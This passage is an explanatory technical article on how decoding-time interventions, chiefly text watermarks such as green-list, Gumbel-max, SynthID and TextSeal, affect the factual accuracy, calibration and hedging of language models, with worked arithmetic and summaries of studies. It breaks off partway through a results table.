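# Side effects of decoding-time interventions on the truthfulness and calibration of language models

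## How a model's next word is chosen, and what truthfulness, calibration and hedging mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns in its training text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's numerical output into words each time someone uses the model. A decoding-time intervention is a change to this procedure that leaves the weights alone. Developers use such interventions to hide an identifying signal in the text, force the text into a format that other software can read, reduce repetition, or strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as agreeing with the user.

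Most of these aims have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. But the same procedure chooses every word, including those that carry facts, so a change meant for style or format could also alter a date or drop a "probably". How often this happens is disputed. Anthropic states in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that the hidden signal in Claude's text has no practical effect on its quality or content. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that such signals could leave scores on medical exam questions largely intact while making the reasoning behind the answers worse. Their models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Most controlled tests in this area also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

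### From scores to words

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, give for it, the probability of token i is

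pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit, T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Let the logits be 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives Canberra 66.5%, Sydney 24.5% and Melbourne 9.0%. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the logits before the exponential acts on them, and a higher one shrinks them:

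| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.47 |

The last column gives the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens at a step. It is zero when one token has all the probability. With three tokens, it peaks at 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

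A step can have high entropy because several words would fit or because the model is unsure of a fact. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" can be followed by "overcast" or "grey", and the choice matters little. In the Australian example, only one of the candidates is correct, and the model is unsure which. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these two cases, and neither can an intervention that uses only the probabilities.

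A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which in this example is "Canberra" at any temperature. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 about one run in four would name Sydney. Many systems sample from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, top-p sampling keeps Canberra and Sydney, whose probabilities add up to 91%, and drops Melbourne.

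The chosen token is added to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute new logits for the next position. Substituting one token can therefore lead to further errors. If the model outputs "Sydney", it generates every later sentence from text that contains the error, and it may justify the wrong answer in its explanation.

### Where the four interventions act

Activation steering acts earliest, by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model uses to compute the logits. Developers use it to shift a behaviour, such as tone or readiness to refuse, without retraining the model.

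A logit penalty subtracts from the scores of chosen tokens, most often tokens that have already appeared, and is usually meant to stop the text from repeating itself. In the toy example, if "Canberra" had appeared earlier and the penalty lowered its logit by 1.5, "Sydney" would be the most likely next token, at 50.6%.

Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a required format or grammar and rescales the remaining probabilities. This guarantees that a program can read the output, for instance as a table or a database entry. If the format ruled out "Melbourne", the probability of "Canberra" would rise to 73.1% and that of "Sydney" to 26.9%.

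A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the decoder places in the text by influencing which tokens are chosen, so that someone with a secret key can later detect it. Rieff and colleagues explain that some schemes raise the probability of certain tokens, which the key determines. Distribution-preserving schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, and says it changes only the source of the randomness, so the key and the few preceding words, rather than an ordinary random number, determine the choice between "overcast" and "grey".

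Companies watermark text partly to show where it came from and, in the European Union, partly to comply with the law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has also covered systems that were on the market before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, which commits them to putting an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

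The Commission's final guidelines exclude short outputs, source code and translations from the duty, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. A watermark may be applied more widely than the law requires. Anthropic is including translations and applying its watermark worldwide at launch because it lacks a durable way to confine it to one region. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

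The code links the 200-token threshold to the watermark's reliability, which it connects with text length. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, gave critics a different defense of the threshold, that quality suffers only in very short texts. "Quality" in such exchanges usually means how well the text reads, so a text can have high quality in this sense and still contain a factual error, such as the wrong city.

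### Accuracy, faithfulness and truthfulness

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's answers that agree with the facts. When the task includes a source text, such as a report to summarise or a patient's file, the standard is instead agreement with that text, which is called faithfulness. The two standards conflict when the source is wrong. If an article says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, a faithful summary repeats the mistake, and correcting it makes the summary unfaithful.

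The medical audit by Rieff and colleagues covers both kinds of failure. One watermarked answer mentioned "Naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that does not exist, which is an error about the world. The audit has a separate category for errors against the supplied text, where an answer invents details about the patient in the exam question. It labels an answer faulty-but-correct if it picks the right multiple-choice letter but has at least one such defect in its reasoning. A test that marks only the letter gives these answers full credit, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the markers checked.

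Truthfulness, in the sense used here, means asserting only what one has grounds to assert. It differs from accuracy, which is whether an answer matches the facts. A model that guesses that Canberra is Australia's capital, and states the guess as fact, is accurate but not truthful. A model can also have some grounds for a false answer, as when nearly all its training texts on a subject repeat the same error.

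A model's grounds for a claim are hard to observe from outside, so experimenters tend to measure truthfulness indirectly, by counting false assertions or by checking whether the model expresses more doubt on questions it gets wrong. A model can score well on the first measure by not answering, and the second requires some figure for the model's confidence.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

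The most direct measure of a model's confidence comes from token probabilities. In the toy example, the model's confidence in "Canberra" at a temperature of 1 is 66.5%. For an answer several tokens long, researchers multiply the token probabilities or average them in some way. The result applies to one wording, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. For example, the probability of a single answer may be split between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra".

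Token probabilities are also the measure that interventions change most directly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 66.5% to 86.7%, even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia. Penalties and constraints also change the probability without adding information. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to measure it before or after the intervention, and the two measurements can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model has become overconfident.

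A second figure is the confidence that the model states in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Chatbot users can see this figure but usually can't see the token probabilities. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its text, so it need not match the underlying probabilities, and an intervention that changes word choice can change it.

The third figure comes from agreement across repeated samples. If an experimenter asks the model the same question ten times and seven answers name Canberra, the confidence is 70%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same, and the figure depends on the decoding settings. Greedy decoding, for example, should give ten identical answers, which makes the resulting 100% meaningless.

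Repeating one prompt also misses a good deal of instability, because an answer that looks stable over ten runs can change when the question is reworded. Camuffo and colleagues, who study the use of language models to label business documents, advise researchers to vary the prompt and the model as well as draw repeated samples. In their demonstrations, choices as small as how a prompt was phrased or which model was used shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

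### Calibration and its two usual scores

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. An intervention can break this match by changing accuracy or confidence without changing the other. If accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while confidence stays at 70%, the model becomes overconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. The experimenter sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

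ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both scores. A model that gave every answer 50% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

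Here are three imaginary models that have each answered ten questions and got six right:

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five answers at 90%, three right; five at 60%, three right | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | Ten answers at 60%, six right | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | Five answers at 80%, four right; five at 40%, two right | 0 | 0.200 |

For model A, the answers given at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.30. Those given at 60% confidence are also right 60% of the time, so they have no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the three right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 1.65. At 60%, the three right answers contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 1.20. Dividing the combined 2.85 by the ten answers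 gives a Brier score of 0.285.

Models B and C both have a perfect ECE, but a reader can use only C's confidence to decide which answers to check, because B's is the same for every answer. An intervention that turned C into B would leave accuracy and ECE unchanged but worsen the Brier score. The Brier score also changes whenever accuracy does, so a worse score does not by itself show that calibration has suffered. It makes sense to look at ECE and the Brier score alongside accuracy.

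ECE has further weaknesses that matter in small experiments. Overconfident and underconfident answers within one group cancel out, so the result depends on where the experimenter draws the boundaries between groups. Chance alone also produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a group contains five answers at 90% confidence, the nearest possible accuracies are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model will show an error above zero.

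### Hedging, abstention and safety training

Hedging is wording that signals doubt, such as "probably", "may" or "I am not sure". A hedge is often only a token or two long, so an intervention can easily add or remove one without changing the rest of the sentence. More hedging does not by itself mean better calibration. Hedges help readers only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so a model that attaches "probably" to every answer gives no guidance about which answers to doubt.

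Abstention means declining to answer, and it complicates comparisons of accuracy. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 45 right. The first model is more accurate over all 100 questions (60% against 45%), but the second is more accurate over the questions it attempted (90% against 60%) and makes only 5 false statements, compared with the first model's 40. An intervention that makes a model abstain more often can therefore lower its accuracy over all questions and raise its accuracy over attempted ones, without changing the information stored in the model.

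Declining to answer because the model doesn't know also differs from refusing a request because it looks harmful, although the two can sound similar ("I can't help with that"). Refusals of the second kind come largely from safety training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text and teaches a model to be helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with harm. Safety training also affects when a model hedges and when it admits to not knowing, so an intervention that disturbs the effects of this training may change those behaviors as well as the refusals.

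## The view that a careful watermark costs no accuracy

Watermark designers make the most detailed case that an intervention can leave accuracy unchanged. The green-list watermark does change the model's probabilities, but its designers argue that the change is tiny when the model is confident and favors neither right nor wrong answers when it is unsure. Designers of distribution-preserving watermarks, such as the one Anthropic uses for Claude, argue that their watermarks don't change the probabilities on average.

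### How a green list works

The green-list method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the decoder takes four steps:

1. It feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. In the private version a secret key goes in as well.
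2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples as usual.

The same token can be green after one word and red after another, so the watermark favours no word permanently. Anyone who knows the hash function and the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

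z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the bar at z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, which unmarked text should clear about three times in 100,000. At δ = 2, watermarked texts from a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of them.

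An earlier version of the watermark in the same paper banned red tokens. This damages text that has only one sensible continuation. For example, the ban would rule out "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red. A bias does less damage because a red token remains the most likely choice if its original lead is large enough.

In an appendix on factuality, Kirchenbauer and colleagues extend this reasoning to truth. When the model is highly confident about the next few tokens, such as those in a person's name, the bias does not change them, whether they are right or wrong. When the model is uncertain, the truth of the output would depend on chance even under ordinary sampling, and the watermark is as likely to promote a true continuation as a false one.

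### The arithmetic of the bias

A small example tests this argument. Let δ be 2, let half the vocabulary be green, and let one correct token compete with one wrong token. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e², or 7.39. If the correct token starts at 0.60 and is red while the wrong token is green, its probability falls to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 7.39) = 0.17. In the reverse case it rises to 0.92. If both tokens have the same colour, the bias cancels and the probability stays at 0.60. The four colourings are equally likely, so the correct token's average probability is (0.17 + 0.92 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.57.

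| Correct token before | Correct green, rival red | Correct red, rival green | Average over all colourings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.977 |
| 0.85 | 0.977 | 0.434 | 0.778 |
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.169 | 0.571 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.831 | 0.083 | 0.429 |

The push is even only at 0.50. A token above one half has less room to rise than to fall, so it loses on average. Since the two probabilities always add up to 1, its rival gains the same amount, which is why the rows for 0.60 and 0.40 mirror each other. To see that this holds for any bias, let d be the correct token's lead over its rival (0.20 when the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40). When the colours differ, the average lead becomes

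d × (1 − t²) / (1 − t²d²), where t = (e^δ − 1) / (e^δ + 1)

For any positive δ, the fraction is below 1 unless one token already has all the probability. The most likely token's advantage therefore shrinks, whichever token it is.

Raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.4 would also lower a correct token's probability from 0.60 to 0.57, and raising it to about 1.2 would lower 0.99 to 0.977. The watermark lowers the probability more if the wrong answers consist of many unlikely tokens rather than one likely token, because about half of the unlikely tokens are green at every step. A correct token at 0.60 would then average 0.49.

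So the designers' argument holds for a near-certain token and for an exact tie, but not for the range between them, where the loss in the two-token case peaks at about 7 percentage points. Whether accuracy falls overall depends on how often the model's most likely token is right, and in a competent model it usually is. Small losses also add up over a long answer. If an answer needs ten tokens, each with a 0.99 chance of being right without the watermark, the watermark lowers the chance of getting all ten right from 90% to 79%.

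### The TriviaQA test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested Google's FLAN-UL2 and BigScience's BLOOMZ on 50,000 TriviaQA questions, which have short factual answers. The models saw no worked examples and used greedy decoding. A watermark with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2 lowered the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one from 37.4% to 33.6% for FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ.

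The drop, which the paper describes as less than 4 points, amounts to roughly 1,900 fewer correct answers for each model, or more than a tenth of those it had previously answered correctly. With 50,000 questions, chance explains only a few tenths of a point. The paper nevertheless presents the result as some evidence that a watermarked model is unlikely to stray far from its usual behaviour. The loss occurred even though the watermark was barely detectable. The detection score for FLAN-UL2's answers was 0.40, far below the threshold of 4. In an answer of five to ten tokens, that is about half a green token more than chance.

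Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the set-up something of a worst case, and the arithmetic supports this. Under greedy decoding without the watermark, a correct token with probability 0.60 is always chosen. With the watermark, it is not chosen when it is red and its competitor is green, which happens one time in four. A correct token with a single competitor is certain to be chosen only if its probability is above 0.88. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so some of the lost answers may have been right. Both models are several generations old, so the figures are better read as a sign that a watermark can reduce accuracy than as an estimate of the loss in current systems.

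### Replacing the dice

In November 2022, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described another approach in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. It replaces the random numbers used in sampling with the output of a cryptographic function, which looks random to anyone without the secret key. Aaronson said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that this gives watermarking with "zero degradation of the model output quality".

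For each candidate token i, the function computes a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself. The decoder picks the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the token's probability. An unlikely token has a large exponent, so its value is close to 0 unless rᵢ is very close to 1.

Here are two draws for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", with the probabilities from the earlier example and made-up numbers for two keys:

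| Token | p | r, key A | r^(1/p), key A | r, key B | r^(1/p), key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Key A produces "Sydney" and key B "Canberra". Over all possible keys, "Canberra" wins exactly 66.5% of the time. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, which presents a watermark from Meta, set out the proof. Because r is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln r behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Dividing it by p gives the waiting time for an event that happens p times per minute. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the shortest wait, so the rule amounts to a race between alarm clocks that ring at rates p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that clock i rings first is

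∫₀^∞ pᵢe^(−pᵢz) × e^(−(1−pᵢ)z) dz = ∫₀^∞ pᵢe^(−z) dz = pᵢ

The first factor is the density of clock i ringing at time z, and the second is the chance that no other clock has rung by then. The method is usually called Gumbel-max because, in an equivalent form, the decoder adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

To detect the watermark, the holder of the key recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because the watermark tends to select tokens with a high r. A near-certain token is selected whatever its r, so it carries almost no signal. Aaronson's example on AXRP is "The ball rolls down the", which the model continues with "hill" more than 99% of the time. The amount of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the average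 entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples it. At a temperature of zero there is no randomness for the watermark to replace, so Aaronson limits the scheme to temperatures above zero in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

### What the guarantee covers

"Distortion-free" has meant several things in this literature. Google DeepMind's paper on SynthID-Text, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, ranks the definitions from weak to strong. The weakest, single-token non-distortion, requires each token to come out with its original probability, averaged over the random seed. Single-sequence non-distortion requires the same of whole responses. For every prompt x and every response y,

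average over keys k of P(y | x, k) = P(y | x)

where the right-hand side is the unmarked model's probability.

This stronger property is the one that matters for accuracy. If each response scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the expected score is the sum over all responses of probability times score. So if the averaged probabilities are unchanged, the averaged accuracy is too. The same reasoning applies to any other property of a single response, including whether it hedges or declines to answer.

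The weaker property does not imply the stronger one, because when the same few tokens occur twice in a text, the function returns the same numbers both times. The two choices are then correlated, and the text can get stuck in a loop. Repeated context masking addresses this by sampling normally whenever a stretch of context has already appeared. Sander and colleagues left it out of their main tests, reasoning that such repeats are rare when the function reads at least three preceding tokens.

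The guarantee holds on average over all keys, but any one response depends on a particular key, and the guarantee's practical value is disputed. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) reports lower truthfulness under both Gumbel-max and green-list watermarks.

### SynthID's tournament and the Gemini test

A practical drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt and key always produce the same text. SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness by running a knockout tournament for each token. A seed derived from the key and the last four tokens determines a set of functions, each of which scores every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1. With three functions, the decoder draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate in each pair with the higher score under the first function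 advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The second and third functions decide the next two rounds in the same way, and the final winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion draws per token if the decoder drew candidates one by one, but it can compute each round's effect on the probabilities directly.

A single match shows why this adds no bias. Suppose again that the correct token has probability 0.60 and one rival has 0.40. Both candidates are the correct token with probability 0.36, and they differ with probability 0.48. If the correct token has the higher score, it wins whenever the candidates differ, and its chance rises to 0.84. If the rival has the higher score, the correct token wins only when both candidates are the correct token, and its chance falls to 0.36. If the scores are equal, its chance stays at 0.60.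 The rise and the fall are both 0.24, so they cancel out, whereas the green-list bias turned the same 0.60 into 0.92 or 0.17. With three candidates per match, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.22, and the changes would no longer cancel out. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate setting, which makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces quality somewhat.

In by far the largest test described here, Google DeepMind tried the two-candidate version on users of its Gemini chatbot. The system sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Researchers then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Google then turned the watermark on for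 Gemini.

The ratings are good evidence about problems that users notice at once, such as garbled sentences, loops or answers that miss the question, but much weaker evidence about factual accuracy. People often ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so a fluent answer with a wrong date can still get a thumbs-up. The ratings also cover only the responses that users chose to rate. Suppose that a watermark turned one in 100 rated answers from right to wrong, and that one in 50 of the people rating those answers noticed and gave a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The thumbs-down rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, which is no larger than the difference treated as noise in the test.

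Google DeepMind nevertheless presents the method on its product page as a way to watermark text without compromising "quality, accuracy and creative output". A smaller study gives some further support for the claim about accuracy. Raters compared a 7-billion-parameter model's watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects, including correctness. But the questions called for explanations several sentences long, and a rater comparing two plausible explanations will catch only the errors they recognise.

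### Benchmark scores under TextSeal

Benchmarks with known answers avoid that problem. Sander and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-27B on 12 of them, with and without a watermark called TextSeal. TextSeal uses the Gumbel-max rule but switches at random between two keys so that its output can vary. At a temperature of 0.6, the model averaged 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, where the watermark is stronger, it averaged 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

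SimpleQA, a set of short questions with a single correct answer, is the benchmark closest to plain factual recall. The watermarked model scored 16.0% on it at the lower temperature, against 15.8% without the watermark, and 13.7% against 15.5% at the higher one. Sander and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, and they repeated five of the benchmarks with five keys or random seeds to show how much scores vary between runs. On HumanEval, a programming test, the watermarked model trailed by 3.7 points in the main comparison, partly because it left out an import line that the code needed, but it was half a point ahead in the repeats. The drop on SimpleQA at the higher temperature may also be noise, but the repeats did not include SimpleQA and covered only the lower temperature.

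The same paper includes one of the few direct checks of whether a watermark changes how often a model declines to answer. A second model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 6,000 questions in five languages with and without the watermark. In 21 cases only the watermarked version refused, and in 15 only the unwatermarked one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

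## The view that watermarks cause factual errors that fluency scores miss

Critics of watermarking argue that it causes errors in the dates, names and steps of reasoning within an answer, while the text still reads well. Benchmark scores can miss these errors because they usually depend on the last line of the answer, such as a letter or a number. Two studies from 2026 make this case in the most detail. One required the model to take facts from a given passage, and the other used an AI judge to read the reasoning behind answers to medical exam questions. The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters.

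### Taking facts from a supplied text

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, paired short Wikipedia passages with 1,000 questions that the passages answer. There were 250 questions each about numbers, dates, identifiers (such as names and legal citations) and descriptive facts. A model answered every question with and without a watermark, under the same sampling settings and random seeds. An answer counted as wrong if it left out a required fact, changed a value or contradicted the passage. For numbers, dates and identifiers, the researchers applied these criteria using matching rules that allowed for harmless differences, such as another date format.

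Because the passage contains the answer, gaps in the model's knowledge matter little. The outcome measure is net loss, defined as the share of answers that went from right to wrong under the watermark minus the share that went from wrong to right.

Three of the six watermarks are the green-list method, Gumbel-max and a version of SynthID. SWEET is a green-list method that skips steps where the model is nearly certain. DiPmark shuffles the vocabulary with the key and shifts probability toward one end of the shuffled order, in a way that preserves the probabilities on average. GumbelSoft is a variant of Gumbel-max designed for more varied output. For a fair comparison, Ye and colleagues tuned the watermarks to the same detectability, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. The table gives the net loss for Llama 3.1 8B, in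 percentage points:

| Watermark | 50% detectability | 90% detectability | 98% detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

At 90% detectability, the green list reduced the number of correct answers by 129 per 1,000 questions, and the SynthID-style watermark reduced it by 27. Results were similar for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, where the green list lowered accuracy by 14.4 and 13.7 points.

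Green-list watermarking reduced accuracy most for numbers and dates. In one example, the unmarked model correctly gave a patient's fasting glucose range as 145–162 mg/dL and the night-time low as 78. The watermarked answer gave 145–160 and about 73. Both answers read like a clinical note, and a reader would need the source passage to tell which was right.

These losses are probably larger on this task than they would be in an essay. An answer taken from a passage is highly predictable, which leaves few places for a watermark signal, so the watermark must be strong to reach 90% detectability. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty for green-list methods in predictable text. But summaries, patient notes and answers based on search results are also predictable, and a wrong figure in them can do harm.

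Ye and colleagues also tested TextSeal, the watermark that made no measurable difference to Qwen 3.5-27B's average benchmark scores in Meta's tests. At 90% detectability, 7.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points. Sampling normally changes some answers in both directions, so the 7.7% alone would overstate the harm.

### How the correct token loses its lead

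Ye and colleagues explain the errors with what they call the factual margin. At a step where the model must state a fact, the margin is the score of the correct token minus the score of its strongest rival:

margin = z(correct token) − max z(any other candidate)

A watermark can shrink this margin in two ways. It can change the scores at the current step, or it can have changed earlier words, so that the model now computes its scores from a different text. For any token y,

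change in score = [z̃(y | marked text) − z(y | marked text)] + [z(y | marked text) − z(y | unmarked text)]

where z is the model's own score, z̃ is the score after the watermark has acted, and "text" means everything up to this point. The first bracket is the push on the current token. The second is the drift caused by earlier changes.

Suppose that a passage gives a meeting's date as May 12 and that the main rival is May 21. The numbers here are invented. Let the correct date lead by 3 without a watermark. An earlier swap of "session" for "meeting" weakens the link to the passage and cuts the lead by 1.5, and a green-list bias of 2 then happens to favour the wrong date. With only these two candidates and a temperature of 1, the results are:

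| Condition | Lead of the correct date | Chance of the correct date |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 3.0 | 95% |
| Push only | 1.0 | 73% |
| Drift only | 1.5 | 82% |
| Push and drift | −0.5 | 38% |

The wrong date becomes the more likely choice only when the two effects combine. The designers' argument about confident tokens accounts for the push but not for drift, which can lower the model's confidence before the watermark acts on the fact itself.

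The evidence for drift comes from attention, which a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Ye and colleagues watermarked the ordinary words of an answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. They then added up the model's attention to the passage tokens that state the fact. For all six methods, this sum fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect. In a second test, they asked three questions about one passage and moved the target question from first place to last. With a watermark at 90% detectability, attention to the relevant fact was lower when the question came later, while position mattered much less without a watermark.

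Attention weights are only a rough sign of what information a model uses, and Ye and colleagues don't treat them as a full explanation. They use a repair experiment to show that the lost attention contributes to the errors.

### Two repairs

To protect facts, the first repair uses software to extract names, dates, numbers and similar items from the passage, and the watermark leaves the scores of those tokens unchanged. The second repair counters drift by raising the model's attention to the parts of the passage that state facts. The increase depends on how strong the watermark is in the text so far and how far along the answer is. Ye and colleagues fitted this relationship on separate data. After each repair, they retuned the watermark to restore the same level of detectability.

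For the green-list watermark on Llama 3.1 8B at 90% detectability, the first repair cut the net loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and adding the second cut it to 0.9. At 98% detectability, which required a stronger watermark, the first repair cut the loss from 22.3 points to 8.7, and both together still left a loss of 6.3.

These figures suggest that most of the damage at 90% came from the push. The damage that the first repair removed stayed about the same at every position in the answer, while the remaining damage grew and became the larger part after about 70 tokens.

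This split between push and drift is approximate. Ye and colleagues' rule gives no bias to tokens from the passage, but it can still give one to a wrong token that isn't in the passage, so some of the remainder may be push. The attention repair might also help a model without a watermark, but the unwatermarked model used for comparison didn't get the repair, so some of the drop from 2.4 points to 0.9 could be a general gain in accuracy.

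Both repairs need a passage from which to extract the facts. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such passage, so its developer would need another way to tell which tokens to protect. One option is to protect the tokens the model is most certain about, which is roughly what SWEET does, but SWEET lost slightly more than the plain green list. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens have entropy above SWEET's cut-off, so the watermark still acts on them. This fits the arithmetic of the bias, in which a correct token loses the most probability when the model favours it but is not certain.

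### Why perplexity is a poor guide to factual errors

Researchers who check a watermark's effect on fluency often use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as one drawn from ten equally likely tokens.

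Because perplexity is an average over tokens, one wrong fact hardly changes it. In a 100-token answer with a perplexity of 1.45, replacing a correct digit that had a probability of 0.9 with a wrong one that had 0.05 raises perplexity to 1.49 if nothing else changes. A harmless but unusual synonym could raise it more.

A wrong fact can have low perplexity. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the passage names the precedent "Doe v. Smith", but the model with the SynthID-style watermark wrote "Doe v. Smithson". The wrong answer had a perplexity of 3.31 and the correct unmarked answer 4.17, so a fluency check would have scored the error as better. The perplexities of correct and incorrect factual tokens also overlapped heavily, including among the tokens with the lowest perplexity.

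They also compared their repairs with two general methods for reducing factual errors. DoLa contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers, and DeCoRe targets the parts of the model that retrieve information from the context. The table shows the results for the green list at 90% detectability:

| Setting | Net factual loss (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0 | 1.45 |
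| Green list | 12.9 | 12.98 |
| Green list with DoLa | 9.6 | 2.84 |
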